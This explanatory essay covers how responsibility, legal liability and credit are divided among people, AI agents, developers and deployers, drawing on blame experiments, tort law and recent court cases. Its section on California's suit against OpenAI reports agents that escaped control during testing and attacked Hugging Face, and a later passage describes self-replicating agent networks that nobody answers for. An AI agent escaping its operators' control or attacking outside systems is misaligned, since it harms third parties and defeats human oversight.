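Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person in this position contributes. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and X the human's decision. The human's share is:

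Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the Shannon entropy of the decision, −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which measures how hard the decision is to predict. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's recommendation. The share is 0 when the recommendation completely determines the decision, and 1 when knowing the recommendation doesn't help to predict the decision.

Suppose the agent marks half of a batch of unusual payments "pay" and the other half "hold", and the clerk makes the final decision. If the clerk overrules both kinds of recommendation equally often, H(X) is 1 bit.

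| How often the clerk overrules the agent | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% |
| 2% of the time | 0.14 | 14% |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 | 47% |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 100% |

The formula doesn't account for the quality of decisions, so the clerk in the last row, who ignores the agent and tosses a coin, gets a share of 100%. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show whether a particular check would have prevented a particular loss. It is more useful before an accident, for finding reviewers whose approval is only a formality.

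In Douer and Meyer's model, rational people rely more on a machine the better it is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling cases apart, and both weigh mistakes the same way, the human's share of responsibility falls below 20%, even though the human always has the final say.

People don't always behave as the model predicts. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students judge whether factory items were defective, based on the length of a rectangle and a machine's verdict. In one condition, the machine was right 87% of the time, while the students alone would have been right only about 69% of the time. The model predicted a human share of 12%, but the actual share was 46%. The students gave too much weight to their own judgement and would have done better by copying the machine. In the other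 three conditions, the predictions were within 13 percentage points of the actual shares. Telling reviewers that they are fully responsible for the result could well lead them to give their own judgement even more weight and overrule a machine that is usually right.

### A false alarm at a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a real job at a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that one is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a container as empty when it still holds milk. Flushing that container costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead climb a ladder and look inside, but if the container is empty, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

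True alerts outnumber false ones by about 3,900 to one. Operators estimated that their memory of whether a container was empty was right nine times out of ten. Even when an operator thinks there is still milk inside, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. In that case, flushing costs about 11 shekels on average and checking costs about 748, so the best policy is to flush after every alert. The alert completely determines the decision, so the human share of responsibility is zero.

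The researchers then asked five employees about three imaginary incidents. In one, an operator flushed a container that the shift manager had filled half an hour earlier, which wasted 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought this was mostly the correct action. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, held the operator fully responsible. In another incident, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay. An operator at this dairy could therefore expect some blame both for trusting an alert and for doubting one.

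Douer and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal. They treat the managers' answers as biased, but the shift supervisor reasonably pointed out that the operator could have called to ask, an option the calculation leaves out. A container's milk lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is almost certainly false, and the shift manager would have known this at once.

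Still, the control room gets about 144 alerts a day, and preventing a wrong flush is worth only about 1.30 shekels per alert on average. Nobody would want the operator to call about all of them. It would be better if the screen showed when each container was last filled. If it didn't, its designers bear more responsibility than the operator.

### How people assign blame

In larger experiments, people also shifted responsibility towards the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale. The table shows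 the same human member's average score with a human partner and with an AI partner.

| Study | Participants | Person judged | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | An employee | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| 2, minor harm | As above | An employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4, own team | 601 across both versions | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |
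| 4, another team | As above | "Jo" | 55.1 | 64.1 |

Having an AI partner added between 7 and 13 points to the human's responsibility score. The paper's summary table gives 14 as the largest difference, but 13 fits its statistical analysis better. People took on more responsibility when paired with an AI, despite the usual tendency to deflect blame. But in the first study they still rated themselves slightly below the middle of the scale, so a shift towards the human doesn't always leave the human with most of the responsibility. Answers also varied more when the partner was an AI, at least in the first three studies.

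Nyilasy and colleagues think responsibility shifted mainly because of perceived autonomy. In the second study, participants rated the human as much freer to act than the AI, and this difference accounted for about 5 points of the average 12-point shift. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself, because the researchers measured perceived autonomy but didn't vary it. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to justify their earlier answers. The researchers found no sign that a threat to people's self-worth, or their beliefs about the AI's mental abilities, explained the result. They shared their data and code but didn't preregister the studies by publishing a plan in advance.

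They also describe a 50–50 split as the rational answer. That assumes the two members had equal authority and that an AI can bear moral responsibility. Someone who thinks an AI can't might reasonably assign more to the human, or say that the bank was responsible. The scale didn't let participants choose the bank or the AI's developer.

Other experiments, cited by Nyilasy and colleagues, find that people blame an AI more than a human for the same error. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, cite evidence that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants in earlier work usually judged the human and the AI separately, while their own participants judged a team. These results are compatible, because people can judge an AI more harshly than a person when each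 makes the same mistake alone, and still shift responsibility to the person when the two work together.

Research on shared driving helps show when the shift happens. In the published version of the driving studies, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and a second could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some cases, the first driver was on a safe course until the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mainly blamed whichever driver made the mistake, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made little difference.

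In other cases, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Humans then got about 17 points more blame than machines in each of the first two studies. The machine also got less blame for the same failure when the other driver who failed was human. Its rating was 68 when machines filled both roles, 57 when it was driving and a human should have intervened, and 53 when a human was driving and it should have intervened. In the earlier version of the paper, participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain this.

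The size of the gap is uncertain. It was under 4 points in a study where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and under 3 points in the largest study, with 2,000 participants. Like the bank studies, the crash studies used imaginary cases, and nobody's job depended on the answers.

Together, the experiments suggest that people usually blame the party that made the mistake when the evidence is clear. The human is more exposed to blame when both made mistakes, or when nobody knows who did. A good log can therefore protect the clerk by showing that the clerk didn't make the mistake. It may help less if it shows that the agent made a wrong entry and the clerk skipped a check.

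### Safeguards for an investigator

Knowing that $100,000 went missing makes the clerk's decision to approve the payment look worse than it did at the time. One precaution is to plant the same payment in other clerks' ordinary work, with the same screen and time limit. If most of them approve it too, the problem is probably with the job rather than the clerk.

The investigator should also identify the rule that would have prevented the loss and work out what it would cost to follow every day. At the dairy, climbing up to check every alert would cost about 2.9 million shekels a month and save about 5,000, so it would make no sense to blame an operator for not doing it.

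The investigator should also consider the people who set the clerk's quota or chose the agent's permissions, and ask what they knew, what they could have changed and whether that was their job. This helps avoid the forced choice in the bank studies, where the only options were the two members of the team.

An investigator can test for bias by changing one party in the story. The investigator can imagine that a junior colleague with the same error rate, rather than the agent, had prepared the payment. If the clerk now seems less to blame, the investigator needs a reason for the difference, such as a specific instruction to check the agent's work more closely. The fact that the agent can't be blamed isn't a good enough reason, because it doesn't change what the clerk knew or did. The investigator can also imagine that a second AI agent, rather than the clerk, had skipped the check. If the developer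 of the first agent now seems more to blame for the same wrong entry, the clerk may have been serving as a crumple zone.

The clerk should have a chance to explain before anyone decides on blame, and the manager who set the quota shouldn't be the one who decides. The investigator must also be free to conclude that nobody was at fault, however large the loss.

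## Deciding who pays: developer, deployer or user

In the payments case, even if an investigator decides that nobody was at fault, the firm is $100,000 short because it still owes the supplier the money. The firm bears that loss unless it has a legal claim against someone else, and another party's causal share doesn't create a claim on its own.

### Grounds for a claim

*Negligence* is the most general ground. The California Legislature summarises that state's rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test, that skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it prevents on average. The clerk's $0.90 check saves an average of $1,800 on a $100,000 payment, so skipping it was careless. On a $30 payment, the check would save only $0.54, so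 skipping it would be sensible.

Under *strict product liability*, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. This helps victims who can't find out how a developer tested its agent. But an error isn't always a defect. If the developer promised a firm an agent with a 2% error rate and supplied one, the firm got what it paid for. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and damaged property, not lost money.

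An employer's liability for its staff covers wrongs they commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. An outsider who loses money through an employee's carelessness could claim it from the firm. A business can't escape liability for an AI agent on the grounds that the agent isn't an employee. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recalls that after Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Gervais and Nay, in a paper that the law firm Jones Walker discusses, explain that holding the business liable is coherent because the law can attribute an AI system's behaviour to people and companies without treating the system as a person.

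*Comparative fault* reduces a claim in proportion to the claimant's own carelessness. Suppose the developer knew that its agent sometimes copied old account numbers and sold the agent anyway. If the firm sues, the clerk's skipped check counts against the firm. A court that adopted the Shapley shares would award $55,000, though courts also weigh how badly each side behaved. If the agent had performed as the contract required, the developer would probably owe nothing, and the firm would bear the agent's share as well as the clerk's.

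### When one party cannot pay

Now suppose the firm pays bills for a client, and the $100,000 was the client's money. The client sues both the firm and the developer that hid the defect. The court assigns 55% of the responsibility to the developer and 45% to the firm.

Under *several* liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under *joint and several* liability, the client can collect the full damages from either defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share can then seek contribution from the other. The choice matters to the client mainly when one defendant goes bankrupt, because only joint and several liability lets the client collect the bankrupt defendant's share from the other.

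| Who can pay | Client recovers, several liability | Client recovers, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the firm | $45,000 | $100,000, all from the firm |
| Only the developer | $55,000 | $100,000, all from the developer |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, the firm's $55,000 contribution claim is worth little or nothing because the developer is bankrupt. This seems harsh on the firm, but the firm chose the developer and could have checked its finances, while the client may never have heard of it. The case for joint liability is weaker when a solvent defendant who was only 5% at fault has to pay everyone's share.

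Some US states use a compromise between several and joint liability. Suppose the client had ignored a request to confirm the supplier's bank details, and the court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the client, 44% to the developer and 36% to the firm. If the developer is bankrupt, the client recovers $36,000 under several liability and $80,000 under joint liability. Under the compromise, the client and the firm split the developer's missing $44,000 in the ratio of 20 to 36, so the client recovers about $64,300.

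These figures assume that the client can sue the developer. Common-law courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties with no contract. If the claim against the developer fails, the client can still recover from the firm, but the firm can reclaim from the developer only what the contract between them allows.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

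The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should put losses on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. For AI agents, *Position: AI Agents & Liability* (2024) similarly asks who is best able to prevent harm.

Who should take a precaution against the payments agent's errors depends on the precaution. Suppose a routine that compares each account number with the one used last time would catch 90% of the errors. The developer can write it for $200,000 and supply it to 1,000 customers, which comes to $200 each. A firm would spend $20,000 to build its own, or about $225,000 a year in staff time to have clerks check 1,000 payments a day by hand. Clearly, the developer should write the routine. But the firm is in a better position to set a payment limit, because it knows that it hardly ever sends a new supplier more than $10,000, and the developer would have to learn each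 customer's payment habits separately.

The choice of who is liable matters less when bargaining is easy. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can negotiate at little cost will agree on the efficient precaution whoever the law holds liable. If firms had to bear all the losses, they would each pay the developer $200 for the routine. Bargaining fails to produce this result if firms can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, or if the victim is an outsider who has no contract with the firms or the developer.

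Dividing a loss into fixed shares can also discourage a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a repair would cost the developer $60,000 and prevent an average of $100,000 in losses. A developer that always pays 55% of the losses would rather pay $55,000 than make the repair, which is Holmström's problem again. A negligence rule avoids this if the court can tell who was careless. When the firm has taken proper care, a developer that skips the repair owes the whole $100,000, so it makes the repair.

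Even full liability does little to deter a company with few assets. A developer with $1 million in assets will plan as if the most it could lose were $1 million, even if its agent could misdirect $50 million.

### Contracts and insurance

Companies often agree by contract in advance who will bear these losses. Suppose the developer's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, which are $12,000. If the firm pays the client the full $100,000, it can recover only $12,000 from the developer instead of $55,000. The firm could instead negotiate an indemnity, in which the developer promises to cover claims arising from the agent's errors, presumably for a higher price.

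Such contracts bind only the companies that sign them. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (FKKS) as warning that they don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may be sceptical when a party disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled. FKKS's own *Agentic AI Part II* adds that a court may ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing its AI vendor. Developers could also face claims that they failed to warn customers about an agent's limitations.

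A bankrupt developer can't pay an indemnity, so a cautious firm might also require the developer to carry insurance. If a firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $100,000, its average loss is $1,000 a year, and it could reasonably pay somewhat more than that for cover. Insurance would also protect the client from most of the shortfalls in the table. The insurer can give the firm a reason to keep its clerks checking by making the firm pay the first $10,000 of any loss, or by charging less if the clerks catch most planted errors.

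AI agents may be harder to insure than clerks because many agents can fail at once. An insurer covering 1,000 firms, each with a 1% annual risk of misdirecting a $100,000 payment, would pay for about ten losses in an ordinary year, or $1 million in total. If the firms all use the same agent, one bad update could misdirect a payment at every firm and cost the insurer $100 million in a day.

### The EU's new product liability rules

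The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

Suppose an AI agent that controls a family's heating leaves a burner on, and the fire destroys €100,000 worth of their belongings. The installer had skipped a safety test. The family has to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

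- If the family has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
- If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the family needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

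The developer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may remove this defence for some products. If the defect was caused by something within the developer's control, such as an update or a missing safety update, the developer usually can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

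The installer's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the family, though the family ignoring a fire alarm might. When several companies are liable under the directive, the family can claim the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can pursue the others under national law. No contract can limit the family's rights, but a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree to give up its claim against that company.

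None of this would help the payments firm, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Even a consumer whose agent sent their savings to the wrong account would probably have no claim, because the loss was purely financial.

The directive also targets makers and suppliers. A deployer is liable as a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies another developer's agent outside that developer's control and then puts it into service. Otherwise, a victim has to rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it has since withdrawn the proposal, as AIhub notes.

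### California's rule on autonomous AI

The California rule that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy is AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It creates no new right to sue, so a claimant still needs a ground such as negligence. Under the bill's text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, the payments developer can still argue that the clerk should have caught the error.

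Srinivasan (2026), writing for a Berkeley law journal, objects that AB 316 assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. Suppose the payments agent asks another company's agent to read the invoices, and that agent uses a third company's tool to convert them into text. AB 316 would stop all three companies from blaming the AI, but it wouldn't show which of them introduced the wrong number. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems that make such chains traceable before courts have to improvise.

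### A driver and a carmaker

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility between Tesla and a driver who wasn't watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

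Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury had heard evidence about how Tesla marketed Autopilot and how the system performed. The marketing matters when dividing responsibility because a driver who has reason to think the car will prevent a crash is more likely to look away.

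Tesla's part of the compensatory damages was about $43 million. The verdict works like several liability because the plaintiffs can't collect the other $86 million from Tesla, even if McGee can't pay it. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total of $243 million is nearly twice the entire compensatory award, so its 33% share understates what it has to pay.

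Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages. That cap would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. Business and insurance groups also want a reversal, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

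The case also shows why disclosure rules matter. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data didn't exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. The trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

### Google's AI summaries

Google is both the developer and the deployer of AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich barred the company from repeating several false claims about two publishers, which the summaries had linked to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the source each summary cited first, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publishers.

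German courts had treated search engines as indirectly liable for other people's pages, and only after somebody notified them of an obvious violation. But a Munich court treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own statements, for three reasons. The summaries used their own words and structure, they contained claims that weren't in any of the linked sources, and the victims would otherwise have had no adequate remedy, since the websites had never made those claims.

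Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the summaries read as complete answers and gave no sign that they might be unreliable. The payments clerk's skipped check is still relevant, because the firm pays the clerk to check. A person who searches for a publisher has no such duty, and the publisher can't make them check.

The court's reasoning also fits the argument that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it. The court found that Google could have compared its summaries with their sources without contacting anyone. The publishers could only complain after the summaries appeared. They complained on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced a similar summary.

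The judgment is an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, so the court didn't have to divide any damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was preparing to appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees other German courts moving in the same direction. The Federal Court of Justice will consider the issue in an appeal from a court in Hamm.

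### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face that METR had investigated. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

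Foreseeability is likely to be central. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), which will be harder for OpenAI to deny the more incidents it knew about beforehand. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Even if that is true, it could work against OpenAI, because a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee.

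California doesn't need to work out what each of the roughly 700 agents contributed, because it is relying on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, and the orders could matter much more. The penalties could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation.

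### Developers or deployers

Schneier argues that deployers should be liable because an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, just as an employee acts for an employer. A company that hires people to write summaries or give medical advice is responsible for their mistakes. If it could avoid this responsibility by using AI, it would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software. Deployers also choose the agent's tasks and limits, and victims can usually identify the deployer. Schneier accepts that liability could make some uses of AI agents commercially unattractive, which is a sensible result if the harm from those uses outweighs their benefits.

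The case for developer liability is strongest for defects that deployers can't see or repair. A small firm can't retrain a model, and every firm that uses the model shouldn't have to discover the same fault separately. Some US plaintiffs are already suing developers. In a case about hiring software, a court allowed discrimination claims against the vendor Workday to proceed on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes two negligence and two product liability claims, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The product liability claims require a court to accept that ChatGPT is a product rather than a platform or a form of protected speech.

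Following a user's instructions may not protect a developer either. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from using customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had asked the agent to use their accounts, but Amazon hadn't given permission. The case is now before another appeals court.

Commentators disagree about how much the law needs to change. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch recommends targeted refinements to tort law instead of an overhaul. He thinks AI's distinctive liability problems are limited to complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. Two writers in Just Security are less satisfied with current law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants AI companies to answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic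 risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, writes that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

The payments case has a gap of this kind, because an outsider may have no claim against a developer that delivers the promised 2% error rate, however cheaply it could have reached 1%. The outsider then depends on the firm being solvent. Holding the firm and the developer jointly liable would protect the outsider, and the two could still divide the cost by contract. But the developer would then be insuring careless customers, so it would need a contribution claim against them and would have to charge more for its agent.

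In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the White House favours lawsuits over new rules as a way to keep AI safe. That approach depends on courts finding someone liable, but experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. Congress is drafting bills.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals. Their two criteria are how dangerous a system is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

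| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | *Pomeranian*: a city's chatbot for business owners. The city corrects its mistakes and compensates people they harm. | *Fox*: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. The law mostly tolerates it, but its creator may be liable for malice or extreme carelessness. |
| Higher risk | *Pit bull*: a system that prioritises emergency patients. It needs closer regulation, and the hospital or manufacturer can be liable. | *Wolf*: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents. Existing law might not reach anyone. |

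Medieval communities set out to eliminate wolves because no owner could control them or pay for the sheep they killed. Comparing unowned AI agents to wolves helps explain why compensation rules aren't enough for them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were closer to pit bulls that had escaped from their owner, although Farrar presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI built those agents and was running them, and California easily identified a defendant.

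A system's category can also depend on how its deployer uses it. A payments agent that can send at most $100 is like a Pomeranian, but the same agent with permission to send $100,000 may be more like a pit bull. This supports making the deployer responsible for the permissions it grants. The analogy is less helpful for dividing a loss between deployer and developer. Unlike a dog breeder, the developer of an AI agent often keeps retraining it after the sale, and an update can suddenly change the agent's behavior even if the deployer has done nothing.

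## Giving credit for successes

A clerk who carefully checks 1,000 payments entered by an agent stops about 18 wrong ones and misses two. The two that get through may lead to an inquiry or a lawsuit. Those the clerk stops cause no loss to investigate, so the firm may never notice them unless it keeps the agent's original entries.

The arithmetic of causal shares is the same for gains as for losses, but the usual baseline for assigning blame works poorly for assigning credit. Suppose the clerk checks a $100,000 payment carefully and catches an error. Assume again that a careful check catches 90% of errors, including the 50% that a glance would catch.

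| Compared with a clerk who | Average saving due to this clerk |
|---|---|
| Checks carefully | $0 |
| Glances at the payment | $44,000 |
| Doesn't look | $100,000 |

The middle figure is $44,000 because a glance would have missed 40 of every 90 errors that a careful check catches.

Blame is usually measured against a baseline of proper conduct. A clerk who does the job perfectly has contributed nothing relative to that baseline, so a manager who wants to give credit has to choose a lower one, such as what a typical clerk would have done.

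### Full blame, little credit

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can deserve blame for carelessness alone, even if they meant no harm, but to deserve credit they have to put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for a leaflet about a drug and hands it out without reading it. The pharmacist deserves the blame if the leaflet recommends a dangerous dose, but little credit if it's excellent.

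Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to create "achievement gaps" at work. People who used to write reports will supervise the AI that writes them. They will still answer for its mistakes, but they won't be able to claim the good reports as their own achievements. The payments clerk is already in this position, because 980 of every 1,000 payments are right before the clerk sees them.

One objection is that the pharmacist behaved equally badly in both cases and was lucky in one. If so, the example shows only that carelessness earns no credit, which is also true without AI. A pharmacist who rejects six drafts, spots a wrong dose in the seventh and rewrites the paragraph has shown skill and can take credit for it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues can accept this, since their claim is about text that people generate without much skill or effort. How often that claim applies depends on how people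 use the tools.

*AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) contains a more basic objection. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television that he hadn't written his autobiography himself, because he had used AI. Bjerre replies that an author is the person who can answer for a text and need not be its only source. On this view, if the pharmacist is answerable for a leaflet when it is bad, the pharmacist also counts as its author when it is good.

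That's a reasonable way to decide whose name belongs on the cover, but not how much praise that person deserves. A newspaper editor answers for every article in the paper but deserves credit for writing very few of them. Bjerre also cites a 2026 randomised trial in which a second opinion from AI raised the diagnostic accuracy of 70 clinicians from 75% to 82%, while the clinicians kept responsibility. The trial is good evidence that people can use AI without giving up their authority, but it doesn't show who deserves credit for the extra seven percentage points.

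The effort can also come long before the text is written. A novelist who trains a model on twenty years of her own books has put a lot of work into the next paragraph it produces, even if she generates it with one click. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such earlier effort matters to people, in an experiment in four countries, including the UK, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text with a standard language model, a personalised one or no AI.

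Participants generally gave users of a personalised model more credit for beneficial texts than users of a standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful texts, with a partial exception in China. This fits the asymmetry fairly well, because earlier effort increased credit without increasing blame. UK participants also blamed people more for a harmful text if they had used either type of model than if they had used none. The experiment measured people's judgements about what others deserve, and those judgements can be wrong.

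### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Mathematicians had to face these questions in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to one of the field's most famous problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed, called a blowup. OpenAI's agents proved that a blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

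Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on the same approach. They had already found a blowup for the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The mathematician Terence Tao reports in his post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) that by November they had also solved the version of Navier–Stokes with no outside force.

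| Equations | Blowup with a smooth outside force | Blowup with no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Buckmaster and Alpöge, August | OpenAI, early September; Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu, November |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, 5 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November |

Buckmaster says that OpenAI heard about the pair's unpublished progress and adopted their method. He also says they had been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He told OpenAI that he would go public. He attributes the reply, which gave Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) its title, to Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research. Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

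Some of the facts are undisputed. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set its new model to work on the open ones. It later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. OpenAI recognises that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem, and doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize.

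The pair's work could have helped OpenAI in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible help | OpenAI's position | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A rumour suggested that a solution was within reach | The rumour helped to prompt the attempt | Staff messages from around 1 September |
| Staff learned that the pair were using a force, and steered the agents towards it | Separate groups of agents tried the versions with and without a force | Every prompt, with its date, and records of when staff moved agents between groups |
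| Staff or agents read the pair's drafts | Nobody saw the work before its release | Logs of access to the two users' data |
| The model learned from the drafts in training | Unlikely through de-identified data, and impossible for Buckmaster's last two months of Codex prompts | Records of the training data for every version of the model that took part |

The denial in the last row came in two stages. On 8 September, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. A day later it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months couldn't have influenced the system in any way, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. Those two months include the pair's main breakthrough in August, so the second statement answers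 the most serious suspicion. But it doesn't cover prompts from earlier in the project, which had been going for most of a year, and it doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. OpenAI also doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Live Science couldn't establish which sort of account Buckmaster had.

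A peculiar step that appeared only in the pair's private drafts would be much stronger evidence of copying than a shared general method. Scientific American reports that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the forcing approach. Their work was public, and OpenAI's agents could have found it in the stored copy of the internet they were able to read. The agents' logs should show whether they did.

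OpenAI could also rerun the agents with only the problem statements. If the agents found the forced solution again, that would suggest they hadn't needed steering. The rerun would use the same model, so it wouldn't show whether the training data had helped. To test that properly, OpenAI would have to train another model without the drafts. Even the rerun would be expensive, because OpenAI estimated that a customer would have had to pay $15 million for a similar effort.

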